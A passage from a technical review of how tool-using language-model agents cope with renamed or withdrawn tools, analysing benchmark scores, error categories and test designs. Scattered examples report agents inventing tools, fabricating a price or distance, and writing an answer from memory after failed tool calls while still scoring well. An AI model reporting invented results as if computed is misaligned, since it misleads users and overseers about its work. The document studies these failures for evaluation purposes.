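| Llama3-8B, untuned | 35.5 | 31.5 (89%) | 10.7 (30%) | 14.9 | 9.8 (66%) | 8.0 (54%) |
| Llama3-8B, static SFT | 70.2 | 37.2 (53%) | 20.4 (29%) | 29.5 | 13.0 (44%) | 9.0 (31%) |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 (99%) | 61.6 (92%) | 30.3 | 28.9 (95%) | 28.3 (93%) |
| Qwen2-7B, untuned | 48.2 | 41.5 (86%) | 42.4 (88%) | 14.8 | 13.5 (91%) | 11.1 (75%) |
| Qwen2-7B, static SFT | 68.8 | 40.8 (59%) | 47.8 (69%) | 30.8 | 17.3 (56%) | 16.9 (55%) |
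| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 (97%) | 65.3 (92%) | 31.5 | 32.1 (102%) | 27.7 (88%) |

When the server stays the same, static SFT doubles Llama's score on Easy questions, a gain of 34.7 points over the untuned model, and raises Qwen's by 20.6 points. Most of that gain disappears when the tools change. Llama's gain falls to 5.7 points on the `InitializeDatabase` server and 9.7 on the `Init_DB` server, and Qwen's falls to −0.7 and 5.4.

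The ToolEVO models lose very little accuracy when the description no longer matches the server. Although they never trained on the unchanged server, their scores there are close to those of static SFT: Llama scores 3.5 points lower on Easy questions, and Qwen scores no lower. Because the two trainings are otherwise matched, this comparison is the best evidence that training on a fixed server causes the fragility.

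The gap between static SFT and ToolEVO is far too large to come from chance in the choice of questions. For Llama, it is 29 points on the `InitializeDatabase` server and 41 on the `Init_DB` server. A score near 40% on 700 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points if the questions are independent. By the same measure, Qwen's scores of 40.8 with static SFT and 41.5 without it are indistinguishable. A second training run or a third set of changed names could move the scores by more than this standard error.

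The names seem to matter, because Llama does much worse on the `Init_DB` server and Qwen does somewhat better there, even though both changed servers are new to the static models. GPT-4 happened to produce changes that suited one model and not the other. With only two changed servers, a ten-point difference between them is weak evidence about static SFT in general.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of ToolEVO and tested the Llama version on the `Init_DB` server. Without `UpdateTool`, the Easy score fell from 61.6 to 55.4 and the Hard score from 28.3 to 21.9. Without reflection on invocation errors, the scores fell to 41.7 and 15.5, even though the model could still reflect on deprecation errors. A model that stops calling `LoadDB` still has to call `Init_DB` correctly, which takes practice with ordinary mistakes. A good part of ToolEVO's lead therefore comes from skill at correcting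 faulty calls rather than from abandoning the outdated description.

### What retention can and cannot show

A developer choosing between the untuned and the static model should compare their raw scores, where static SFT is ahead or level in every column. Retention is the relevant measure for a claim about overconfidence because it shows how much of its ability a model keeps after the change.

On that measure, static SFT made Llama more fragile on the `InitializeDatabase` server, where the tuned model kept 53% of its Easy score and the untuned model kept 89%. On the `Init_DB` server they kept 29% and 30%, so training did not add robustness there, but the Easy scores don't show that it removed any. The Qwen results are more consistent. The static model lost a larger share of its score than the untuned model on both changed servers and at both difficulty levels.

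The Llama models tie because opposite results on two groups of datasets offset each other. Coffee, flights, Airbnb and Yelp are databases, which models usually reach through `LoadDB` and related tools. On the Easy questions from these four datasets, the untuned model's average fell from 51% on the unchanged server to 5% on the `Init_DB` server, while the static model's fell from 92% to 15%, so the static model retained a larger share of its average. On the other three datasets, the untuned model's average rose slightly, from 15% to 19%, while the static model's fell from 41% to 27%.

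A few database tools that Llama had trouble using could have caused most of the untuned model's large drop in scores, since the same tools serve four of the seven datasets. Changing one tool at a time would show which tools were responsible, and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) does this in its own tests of renamed tools. SciREX contributes almost nothing to either average, because no model scored above 4% on its Easy questions on any server.

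Retention also has a bias against models that solve longer tasks. Suppose a model recovers from each changed tool with probability q, independently of the others, and a question needs k changed tools. The model will then get past all of them with probability

R = q<sup>k</sup>

If q is 0.9, the model retains 90% of questions that need one changed tool but only 66% of those that need four. Static SFT probably lets a model answer questions that need more tools, so its retention could fall even if q stayed the same.

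This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For the two Llama models to have the same q on the `InitializeDatabase` server, the questions the static model solves would have to need about five times as many changed tools as those the untuned model solves (ln 0.53 / ln 0.89 ≈ 5.4). Both models answer questions from the same datasets, and the coffee question from the running example needs only four changed tools. A cleaner test would compute retention only on questions that both models answer correctly on the unchanged server.

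Scores fell less for larger models of the same period, even without special training. On Easy questions, Llama3-70B scored 57.4 on the unchanged server, 52.4 on the `InitializeDatabase` server and 43.1 on the `Init_DB` server. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.2, 63.5 and 60.2, so it retained about as much of its original score as the ToolEVO models did. Its scores dropped more on Hard questions, where it scored 45.3, 35.0 and 32.1 on the same three servers.

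GPT-4o was similarly stable on Easy questions, at 59.0, 54.8 and 56.0. Its scores for the individual Easy datasets on the changed servers are all multiples of four, as they would be if it had answered only 25 questions from each. These scores may therefore be less precise than those of the open models.

### When only one thing changes

ToolQA-D changes names, parameters and response formats together. Chen and colleagues also ran separate tests on the Llama 3 family in which GPT-4 changed only one of these at a time. As mentioned earlier, changing parameters hurt performance most, changing names hurt it less, and changing response formats hurt it least. The static model's scores fluctuated more than the other models' scores.

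The tests included two kinds of name change. One rewords the name, as when `LoadDB` becomes `LoadDatabase`. The other only inserts a special character between its words, as in `Load@DB` or `Node%Check`. Both caused the models considerable difficulty, even though the second leaves the words intact and readable. A model that has written `LoadDB` many times has to interrupt a familiar sequence to add the character, which may be harder than starting a different one, but the tests did not examine the cause.

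The parameter tests made similar changes, such as `keyword` to `SearchQuery` and `DBName` to `TheDBName`. These changes hurt performance more on Hard questions than on Easy ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a hard task takes up more of the model's attention and makes it more likely to overlook the change. A simpler explanation, based on the retention formula, is that hard questions may need more calls, which would give a model more chances to fail even if it handles each call equally well.

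The researchers changed the response format by wrapping each reply in a small structure with a "State" and a "Message". This had little effect on Easy questions and a modest effect on Hard ones. The result fits the earlier point that static SFT rewards a model for taking data from replies. The old call still works when only the response changes, so the model can follow the description and read the answer from a slightly different place.

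### How the models of 2026 cope

ToolQA-D's published scores are for 2024 models. The 2026 studies below use other tests, and they test released models rather than models the researchers had trained with static SFT. They show how well recent models handle changing tools, but they cannot repeat the matched comparison.

Liu and colleagues give scores before and after a change for twelve models. Their benchmark has 201 tasks on 123 MCP servers, and a language model rewrites the servers' code over five rounds. Another model judges how well each agent fulfils the task on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 on the original servers to 6.24 after five rounds, a retention of 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also kept 86%, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 95%, falling from 7.15 to 6.77. (Because the scale starts at 1, these percentages slightly flatter the models.)

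Unlike in ToolQA-D, the agents here see the current descriptions, and this affects which alterations do harm. Replacing a tool raised the score by 0.10 points on average and removing one lowered it by 0.13, whereas adding a tool lowered it by 0.96 and rewriting a description lowered it by 0.81. In ToolQA-D, replacing tools behind an old description lowered the static Llama model's Easy score by about half or more. The tests and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but replacement appears to be a minor problem when the description is up to date.

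High retention can be misleading when a model performs poorly from the start. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model Liu and colleagues tested, scored 3.38 before the changes and 3.41 after them, a retention of 101%, because it failed most tasks on every version of the servers. They therefore propose a score that takes each task's mean over three versions of the servers, subtracts the standard deviation, and averages the result over all tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 6.09 on this measure, GPT-5.4 5.20 and Qwen3.5-9B 3.20.

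Part of the fall may come from the researchers' use of agent runs on the original servers to screen tasks, which gives those servers an advantage. They also tested three models on 50 real older versions of servers and found drops of 4% to 12%. But that comparison goes from the current version to an older one, so it shows that models do worse when a task was written for a different version, not that updates themselves make tools harder to use.

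*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and messier environment. Its 1,588 tasks, 397 of them in the test set, span 42 fields. The tool catalogue goes through six versions, each with roughly 800 to 900 tools. From one version to the next, between 120 and 200 tools disappear and a similar number arrive. Some tools are renamed but keep their function, some split into several and some merge. The agent has to search the catalogue for the tools it needs while talking to a simulated user. The researchers also make some tool descriptions incomplete or outdated but keep the parameter lists correct, so a model can still find the right form of the call.

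GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the highest success rate, 42.3%. Without Codex, the same model scored 31.7%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 41.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 30.0%. The scoring is fairly lenient, because a run succeeds if it makes all the required changes to the database, even if it also makes others.

These low scores do not measure the effect of change. Qiao and colleagues give one overall score for each model, so we cannot compute retention, and the tasks would be hard even if the catalogue never changed. A diagnostic test on DeepSeek-V3.2 gives better evidence about the role of outdated tools. When the researchers supplied every tool that a task had used in any version, the model had difficulty telling the current, efficient options from unavailable or redundant ones. It did better when they supplied only the relevant current tools. Also giving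 it the right order of calls did not improve its performance further.

They also tested agents whose written procedures had gone out of date. The agents began with a library of skills learned on the first version of the catalogue. With that library frozen, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 33.9% and GPT-5.5 averaged 39.6%. Regular small updates raised these averages to 36.8% and 40.8%. Old procedures hurt performance only slightly here, perhaps because the agents could still consult the current tools.

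The harm was much greater in tests by Xu and colleagues, which used six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax-M3. In the hardest condition, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning. For example, it listed priority as 1 to 4 without specifying which end was highest. Agents without earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, and agents with experience of the current version succeeded in all of them. When the meaning had changed since the earlier task, success fell to 23%, and every agent's first attempt used the old meaning.

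The models differed mainly in whether they checked the results of their changes. Qwen3.8-Flash read back the stored result after every change and nearly always corrected its mistake. With full documentation, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never read it back. Agents corrected the error in 94 of the 97 runs in which they made the old call and then read back the result.

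## Error analysis: sorting failed runs by cause

Llama3-8B with static SFT answers about one in five Easy questions correctly on the `Init_DB` server. This score doesn't show why the other runs failed. In one, the model may have called `LoadDB` until it ran out of steps. In another, it may have switched to `Init_DB` but written the new filter incorrectly, and in a third, it may have fetched the right prices but got the arithmetic wrong. Only the first failure would support the claim that the model trusts an outdated description, and each would need a different remedy.

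Even a score finer than pass or fail can hide why a run failed. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an agent that had to use a particular tool to compare the GitHub and GitLab APIs. It never called the tool successfully and wrote the comparison from memory, yet it scored 4.4 out of 10. Only its separate tool-use score, 0.8 out of 10, showed that the tool calls had failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and concludes that reported benchmark gains often obscure recurring failures.

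Error analysis is the usual remedy. Researchers read a sample of failed runs, assign each to a category of cause and count the categories.

### From a random sample to a count

A tester starts by drawing a random sample of failed runs, since the failures people remember are rarely typical. The tester then reads some of these runs in full, including the model's reasoning and the server's replies, before choosing categories. Categories written in advance may not cover unexpected failures.

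Each run should fit exactly one category, which is easier if the categories are defined by things a reader can find in the trajectory. *AgentRx* (2026) turns its categories into checklists of yes/no questions, such as whether the agent attempted a call with concrete arguments at the step where it failed, and whether it had already received tool output relevant to the failing decision.

Four questions would help considerably in sorting failed runs that involve withdrawn tools. Did the server report that a tool had been withdrawn? Did its reply name a replacement? Did the model call the withdrawn tool again? Did it ever call the replacement successfully? Some runs will still fit two categories, so the tester also needs a rule for choosing between them. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) uses a fixed order of priority among its categories to pick a run's primary label.

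Two people should then code the same runs without seeing each other's labels. The share of runs on which they agree can be misleading, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose both coders put 78% of runs in one category, 18% in a second and 4% in a third. Even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.78² + 0.18² + 0.04², or 64%, of the runs. Agreement on 90% of runs would give a kappa of only 0.72. If the runs were spread more evenly over six categories, the same 90% agreement could give a kappa close to 0.9.

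Low agreement between coders usually means a definition is vague, so they discuss the disputed runs, rewrite the definition and code a new batch of runs. The final table should give the number of runs read as well as the percentages.

### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues randomly selected 50 failed runs from each of four models, all on the `Init_DB` server. Two of the models were the statically trained and ToolEVO versions of Llama3-8B. The others were GPT-4o-mini and the large Llama 3 model, which had no training on ToolQA-D. The paper lists the large model as 72B in the error analysis but 70B in the main results. The percentages below are shares of each model's 50 failures.

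| Category | What the model does | GPT-4o-mini | Llama3-70B | Static SFT | ToolEVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated use of deprecated tools | Keeps calling withdrawn tools described in the prompt | 6% | 6% | 78% | 2% |
| Invalid invocation | Tries a new tool but gets its name or parameters wrong | 36% | 68% | 18% | 30% |
| Invocation looping | Can call new tools, but misses or fails to obtain the key information and keeps calling | 16% | 12% | 4% | 42% |
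| Incorrect output | Makes a series of calls and ends with a wrong answer | 16% | 4% | 0% | 26% |
| Instructions not followed | Breaks the required ReAct format | 14% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool misuse | Invents a tool after a deprecation error and keeps calling it | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The static model kept using withdrawn tools in 39 of its 50 failed runs, compared with three runs each for GPT-4o-mini and the large Llama model and one for ToolEVO. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini and the Llama model, which were not fine-tuned on fixed trajectories, recognise deprecation errors but then make mistakes with the new tools. The Llama model made such mistakes in 34 of its 50 failed runs.

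Neither fine-tuned model broke the required format in any of the sampled failures. The static SFT model had learned from its training to write correctly formed calls, but it wrote them for tools that no longer existed.

Chen and colleagues group repeated use and invalid invocation under one heading, "Invocation Error in New Tools", which accounts for 96% of the static model's failures and 74% of the large Llama model's. The static model mostly failed without trying a new tool, whereas the Llama model usually tried one and called it incorrectly, so the combined totals make the two models look more alike than they are.

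### Repeating, carrying on and switching

Chen and colleagues show part of a run in which the model switches successfully. The task is to find the percentage change in the coffee price on 8 March 2012. After finding the opening and closing prices, the model calls `PythonInterpreter` to calculate the change. The server returns a deprecation notice that names `Execute_Python_Script` as the replacement and includes sample code. The model notes the deprecation in its next thought, and its next call uses the new name, the new parameter and the required opening sentence. It gets −0.18 and then records the new tool with `UpdateTool`.

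They do not print any run they classified as repeated use. The three runs below are invented examples of what a coder might find on the `Init_DB` server.

| Call | Run that repeats | Run that carries on | Run that switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `LoadDB`, rejected | `LoadDB`, rejected | `LoadDB`, rejected |
| 2 | `LoadDB`, rejected | `FilterDB`, rejected | `Init_DB`, database loads |
| 3 | `LoadDB`, rejected | `GetValue`, rejected | `FilterDB`, rejected |
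| 4 | `LoadDB`, rejected | `Finish`, with an invented price | `DoFilter_OnDatabase`, rows selected |

The middle run is hard to classify. Chen and colleagues define repeated use as the repeated invocation of deprecated tools, and add that the model fails to detect from the server's feedback that the tool is deprecated. The middle run makes three different deprecated calls. A coder could reasonably classify it as repeated use or, because of its invented answer, as incorrect output. The 78% may therefore include runs of both kinds.

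Some runs continue after a tool call fails. In one example from Lv and colleagues, their fine-tuned model calls a tool to get the distance between two points. The tool returns an error stating that the parameter `mode` must now be 3. The model's next output includes the new value but gives it an invented meaning (one point is now the "main point" and the other a "sub-point"), and the model then looks up a telephone number. In another example, the tool returns only a message that it is unavailable, and the model outputs a false claim that it has calculated a distance of 10343.2.

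### How precise the percentages are

Fifty runs are enough to establish a large difference but not an exact percentage. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a share p among n runs is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 39 of 50 runs it extends from about 65% to 87%, and for 3 of 50 from about 2% to 16%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) would give 3 of 50 a lower limit below zero, which is why the Wilson version is preferable for rare categories.

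The static model's interval is far above those of the other three, so chance in the choice of runs cannot explain the gap. The difference between one run for ToolEVO and three for GPT-4o-mini could easily be due to chance, since ToolEVO's interval is roughly 0.4% to 10%. To estimate the static model's share to within five percentage points, a reviewer would need to read about 260 of its failed runs. The model failed about 1,220 of the 1,430 test questions.

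### From shares of failures to shares of tasks

The 78% is a share of failures, so a model that rarely fails could have the same share and still repeat withdrawn calls in very few tasks. The share of all tasks that fail this way is 78% multiplied by the model's failure rate.

On the `Init_DB` server, the static model failed 79.6% of Easy questions and 91.0% of Hard ones, an average of 85.3%. Repeated use of withdrawn tools accounted for 78% of these failures, or about 66.5% of all tasks. ToolEVO failed 55.1% of questions on average, and the same error accounted for 2% of its failures, or about 1% of all tasks.

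This calculation assumes that the sampled failures were split about evenly between Easy and Hard questions, which Chen and colleagues do not state. The assumption makes little difference, since the static model's figure would be 62% if all 50 runs had come from Easy questions and 71% if all had come from Hard ones.

Applying the same calculation to every category gives the following estimates, as percentages of all tasks. The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

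| Outcome | GPT-4o-mini | Llama3-70B | Static SFT | ToolEVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 35% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Repeated use of deprecated tools | 4% | 4% | 67% | 1% |
| Invalid invocation | 24% | 48% | 15% | 17% |
| Looping or incorrect output | 21% | 11% | 3% | 37% |
| Other errors | 17% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Invalid invocation accounts for practically the same share of tasks in ToolEVO and static SFT. The original table lists 30% for ToolEVO and 18% for static SFT because it reports shares of failures. Repeated use falls by about 65 points from static SFT to ToolEVO, but correct answers rise by only 30 because looping and incorrect output together rise by 34. These errors probably rise because ToolEVO gets past `LoadDB` to later steps, where it can misread a result or make a poor plan. A run stuck at `LoadDB` never reaches those steps.

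The static model gets stuck repeating calls to withdrawn tools in 66.5% of tasks, but stopping those calls would recover roughly one task in three at most. On the unchanged server, where there are no withdrawn tools to call, the model still fails about 50% of tasks on the same average. The change of tools lowers its score by about 35 points. If it can also solve on the unchanged server every task it solves on the `Init_DB` server, then it would have failed nearly half of the tasks it lost to repeated calls anyway.

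### Weaknesses of the analysis

The error table's biggest gap is that it omits the untuned Llama3-8B. ToolEVO and static SFT started from the same model, so the contrast between 2% and 78% is good evidence that training on a changed server prevents the repetition. It does not show that static SFT caused the repetition, because a small untuned model might repeat withdrawn calls just as often. Comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B cannot settle this, since those models differ from the static model in much more than static SFT. There is also no error analysis of the Qwen models, whose scores gave more consistent evidence of harm from static SFT.

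Chen and colleagues do not report how many people coded the runs or how often they agreed. Repeated calls are easy to spot, so agreement on clear cases was probably high, but published examples show that people can read the same run differently. Lv and colleagues write that their fine-tuned model ignores the server's advice to use another tool. In their example transcript, however, the model calls the suggested replacement and gives the same answer as the run they present as correct. They criticize the run's invented intermediate steps in the caption, but a second coder could easily have counted it as a successful switch.

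Giving each run a single label can hide an earlier cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which builds its categories from failed agent runs, points out that one faulty step can cascade into later symptoms. A ToolEVO run in the looping category might have begun with several calls to `LoadDB`, in which case the 2% would be too low. *Are Tools All We Need?* addresses this by giving each failure a primary label that describes the symptom and a separate attribution that identifies the earliest stage at which the model could no longer solve the task.

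A stronger check is to repair the supposed cause and run the task again. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested its own labels this way and recovered 72.4% of failed cases with repairs at the labeled stage. It also warns that labels based on observed failures can lead developers to the wrong fix when the cause is at an earlier stage. In the coffee example, a tester could correct only the description of `LoadDB` in the prompt and see whether the run gets past the first step.

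A smaller doubt is that the wording of the errors may have encouraged retries. According to the message about `PythonInterpreter`, the tool "is deprecated and will be removed in future releases". Programmers normally use this phrase for a function that still works, so a model could reasonably try the tool once more. That might justify a second call but hardly a fifth, and the other three models evidently handled the messages. All four models also always chose the most likely next token, which can make it harder to leave a loop. This cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have raised the static model's figure.

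### Counting repeats automatically

A program can look for repeated calls in every run, which avoids the small sample and the dispute over labels. Lv and colleagues propose a measure for this, the Active Exploration Score:

AES = e<sup>−(n − 1)</sup>

where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool or value. A model that switches after its first failed call scores 1.0. A second failed attempt lowers the score to 0.37 and a third to 0.14.

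Before applying this formula, the program should count calls by tool name rather than looking only for identical calls. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* found that agents treat failures as temporary and retry with slightly different parameters, and a search for exact copies would miss those retries. The program should also keep a separate count for each tool. The coffee question needs four changed tools, so a model that switches immediately every time still gets four deprecation errors, and adding them together would give it a score of 0.05. A run that never calls the withdrawn tool has n = 0, for which the formula gives 2.72, so the tester has to exclude such runs or set their score to 1.

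Lv and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after SFT, a comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' error table. They withdrew one tool at a time, and the server returned an error message that named a replacement. The table gives the average scores.

| Withdrawn tool | Untuned model | After 200 steps of SFT | After 800 steps of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two points | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
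| Coordinates of a place | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Adult ticket price | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

For two of the three tools, the untuned model nearly always adapted at once, but after only 200 training steps it seldom did. Further training did not consistently make the problem worse. This is direct evidence that SFT on clean trajectories can remove a model's existing response to errors, at least in this small, artificial setting.

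However, the low scores do not mean that the fine-tuned model kept repeating the old call. When the distance tool returned an error without naming a replacement, the model's average score after 800 steps was 0.0063. Under the printed formula, a run would need about six failed attempts to score that low, but the model averaged only 2.9 calls per task. The published averages fit a different rule, under which a run that never adapts scores zero. For example, the unrounded score for the distance tool after 800 steps, 0.1156, equals 37/320, and the score for ticket prices, 0.1946, equals 72/370. If this rule was used, the averages are close to the share of runs in which the model adapted immediately.

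The number of calls helps show what the model did instead. If about 320 of the 880 test tasks involved the distance tool, one extra call in each would raise the average by 0.36 calls per task. The untuned model's average rose by 0.41 when the server redirected it from that tool, roughly as expected for one failed call followed by a switch. The fine-tuned model's average rose by 0.02, so in most runs it must have carried on without a second attempt using either the old tool or the new one.

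This differs from the behaviour Chen and colleagues report, perhaps partly because Lv and colleagues withdrew only one tool, so a model that ignored the error could keep using other tools that still worked.

To tell the two behaviours apart, a tester should record what the model does immediately after each tool's first deprecation error. The model may call the same tool again, call another tool from the prompt, call the named replacement, invent a tool name or give a final answer. A program can sort runs into these categories by comparing tool names. Even a perfect count would not show whether a repeated `LoadDB` call came from the prompt or from the model's memory of its training data.

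### Whether other sets of categories would reveal the failure

Most published categories for agent failures would count a repeated `LoadDB` call as a failure but give no sign that an outdated description was involved. Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCP-101*, tested agents on 101 tasks with real MCP servers and sorted the failures into seven types:

- **Planning and choosing tools:** ignoring a requirement, answering from the model's own knowledge without a tool, thinking without acting, and choosing the wrong tool.
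- **Parameters:** syntactic errors, such as a wrong field name, and semantic errors, where the call is well formed but does not fit the task.
- **Output:** misreading a correct result.

The repeated `LoadDB` call would probably count as choosing the wrong tool, an error type that explicitly includes repeating wrong calls until the budget runs out. An agent's poor choice among accurate descriptions would probably count as the same type. If the server had renamed only the parameter, the same misplaced trust in an outdated description would count as a syntactic error. A developer reading the totals might then train the model to write parameters more carefully, even though it had copied the description perfectly.

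One advantage of the results table in *LiveMCP-101* is that it includes correct answers alongside the types of failure, so its percentages are already shares of tasks. Yin and colleagues also checked their language-model judge against human experts on 30 tasks. Weighted kappa was above 0.85 for final results and above 0.78 for trajectories, but it measured agreement on quality scores, not on the seven types of failure.

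*Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* (ICML 2026) sorts failures by the stage at which they occur. Its six categories are No-tool, Routing, Workflow, Request/Parameter, Evidence Use and Runtime. A repeated `LoadDB` call could fall under Routing because the tool is wrong, under Request/Parameter because the server rejects the request, or under Evidence Use because the model does not act on the reply. Evidence Use would be the most informative label, but annotators would need an explicit rule to choose it consistently.

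That study also limited five agents to the tools required for each of 427 tasks, which produced only modest gains. This is a useful test of whether agents fail because they have too many tools to choose from, but it would not expose an outdated description, because the right tool would still be listed with the wrong instructions.

The tasks came from *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which sorts failures into broader categories. Of roughly 6,900 diagnosed failures across 20 models, it classifies 63.3% as cognitive and 36.7% as tool-related. Repeated use of a withdrawn tool belongs to both categories, since the model causes the failed call by not acting on information the server had already sent.

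The checklists in *AgentRx* could also hide the problem. If a model misunderstands a deprecation error, a coder would probably file the run under invalid invocation rather than misinterpretation of a tool's output. The misinterpretation category includes a question for ruling out cases caused mainly by a tool error, including an invalid call, and a deprecation error is a response to an invalid call.

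Classifying tasks by what the researchers changed avoids this ambiguity, because the server-side cause is known in advance and does not have to be inferred from the trajectory. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced one of five kinds of recoverable fault into each task. In one kind, "Specification Drift", a tool's documentation no longer matches its behaviour. Twelve models solved between 29% and 52% of these tasks. The scores do not distinguish an agent that repeats the old call from one that switches and makes a new mistake, but recording the next call after each error would.

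## Telling trust in the prompt from memory of the training tools

A model may keep calling `LoadDB` because it takes the name from the description in its prompt, or because it wrote the name so often in training that it now writes it from memory. Chen and colleagues attribute the repeated calls to trust in the prompt. But their static models were trained on the same twelve tools that the outdated prompt describes, so their tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

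If the model trusts its prompt, the developer can solve the problem by correcting the description, but a model that works from memory may keep calling `LoadDB` even after the developer has removed every mention of the tool.

The static version of Llama3-8B had many chances to memorise the tool list, because it was trained eight times on 35,830 trajectories with the same list in every prompt. Using the list in the prompt and recalling it from memory would have produced the same calls, so static data cannot favour one over the other.

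The ToolEVO models' scores on the unchanged server are slight evidence against memory. These models trained on tens of thousands of trajectories in which `InitializeDatabase` was the call that worked. If they relied only on memory, they would call it on every server, yet they scored about as well as the static models on the unchanged server, where only `LoadDB` works. But those trajectories presumably began with a rejected call to `LoadDB`, so the models had trained on that call too. Chen and colleagues do not report how often each name appeared.

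### Four combinations of description and server

A tester can tell the explanations apart by changing the description and the server independently. The table shows the first call each explanation predicts from a model trained on `LoadDB` when `Init_DB` is the new tool.

| | Server runs `LoadDB` | Server runs `Init_DB` |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt describes `LoadDB`** | Trust: `LoadDB`, works. Memory: `LoadDB`, works. | Trust: `LoadDB`, fails. Memory: `LoadDB`, fails. |
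| **Prompt describes `Init_DB`** | Trust: `Init_DB`, fails. Memory: `LoadDB`, works. | Trust: `Init_DB`, works. Memory: `LoadDB`, fails. |

ToolQA-D covers only the top row, where both explanations predict the same call. They predict different calls in the bottom row. If the prompt describes `Init_DB` and the model still calls `LoadDB` first, it did not get the name from the description.

The tester should record the calls as well as the score, because in the bottom-left cell the server accepts every call from a model that ignores its prompt and returns an error to one that follows it. Developers can create this situation by updating a prompt before the new server goes live.

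A single call can also draw on both sources. A model might take the tool name `Init_DB` from the prompt and the parameter name `DBName` from its training. Tool names and parameters should therefore be counted separately.

Research on code generation already uses the bottom-right combination. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gives models the documentation for an updated programming interface and asks for code that uses it, although the models may have learned the older pattern in training. Another condition gives them only a short notice of the change, and comparing the two shows how much the full documentation contributes.

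A fifth condition would measure memory alone by deleting `LoadDB` from the prompt, without a replacement, and checking whether the model still calls it. An untuned model would be unlikely to produce that exact name. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and tool outputs, similarly starts by testing the model on each question with no tool present.

### Copying from earlier in the conversation

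The old call can also come from earlier in the conversation. Xu and colleagues tested agents that repeat a task after a silent change. The first attempt after the change used the old form in 69% of runs even when the tool definition showed the new one, and in 99% when only the documentation described the change.

These agents were copying their own earlier calls, not following an old description or recalling the tool from training. Where the change affected a field's name or the structure of a request, agents had finished 135 of the 144 earlier tasks without looking anything up, so the conversation contained no old documentation to follow. In 61% of those runs, they still began the next task with the old field. Memory in the weights doesn't explain this, because the same models usually succeeded when they had no earlier task to copy. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no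 longer listed `duration_minutes` but used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

Persistence can arise even with names that no model could have learned in training. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) replaces the names of tools, parameters and outputs with meaningless ones, so the agent has to work out what each tool does by trial and error. Between tasks, the benchmark reassigns some of the names. Agents that had worked out the first set of names then kept testing ideas that earlier results had already ruled out, or fell back on exhaustive search. When reassigned names were combined with random timeouts and step limits, completion fell from 93% to 3%.

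To tell whether a model is trusting the prompt or remembering its training tools, a tester has to rewrite the prompt's worked examples as well as the tool description. The first call is the most informative because the model has not yet made a failed call that it could copy.

### The tests by Lv and colleagues

Lv and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the bottom row. They built twelve tools that look up places in Beijing and return coordinates, telephone numbers, districts, distances and ticket prices. They replaced the real names and telephone numbers with random strings and used different places for training and testing, so a model could not answer from memory of the places themselves.

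One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with 800 steps of SFT on clean trajectories from a set of 6,050 training samples. Another was trained with 280 steps of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own tool calls and gets a reward, weighted 80% for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. On the 880 unmodified test tasks, the untuned model scored 29.3%, the SFT model 82.3% and the RL model 91.4%.

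The researchers then changed one thing at a time, usually a single tool. The table shows retention, which is a model's score after the change as a percentage of its score before. The figures are averages over the altered tools, calculated from the appendix.

| What changed | Untuned | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool has a new name with the same meaning | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Tool's name has an extra word or character | 100% | 93% | 99% |
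| Tool has a random name, such as `Tool_a2fb` | 76% | 79% | 94% |
| Familiar name now has a description that rules out its old use | 71% | 61% | 75% |
| Price tool applies a different discount | 100% | 88% | 101% |
| Tools' inputs and outputs swap places | 69% | 48% | 48% |
| All tools and questions move to a medical setting | 91% | 72% | 96% |
| Reply redirects the model to another tool | 79% | 70% | 98% |
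| Reply gives a new parameter value | 101% | 70% | 92% |

In the first seven rows, the prompt describes the current tools correctly, so a model that trusted its prompt would handle them all correctly. In the last two rows, the description is out of date and the reply contains the correction, as in ToolQA-D.

### Old names against a correct description

Renaming tools hurt the SFT model's score only a little. The model kept 95% of its score when tools had synonymous names, and with random names it kept a slightly larger share of its score than the untuned model did. Evidently it could still find a tool by reading the list, so it did not rely entirely on memory.

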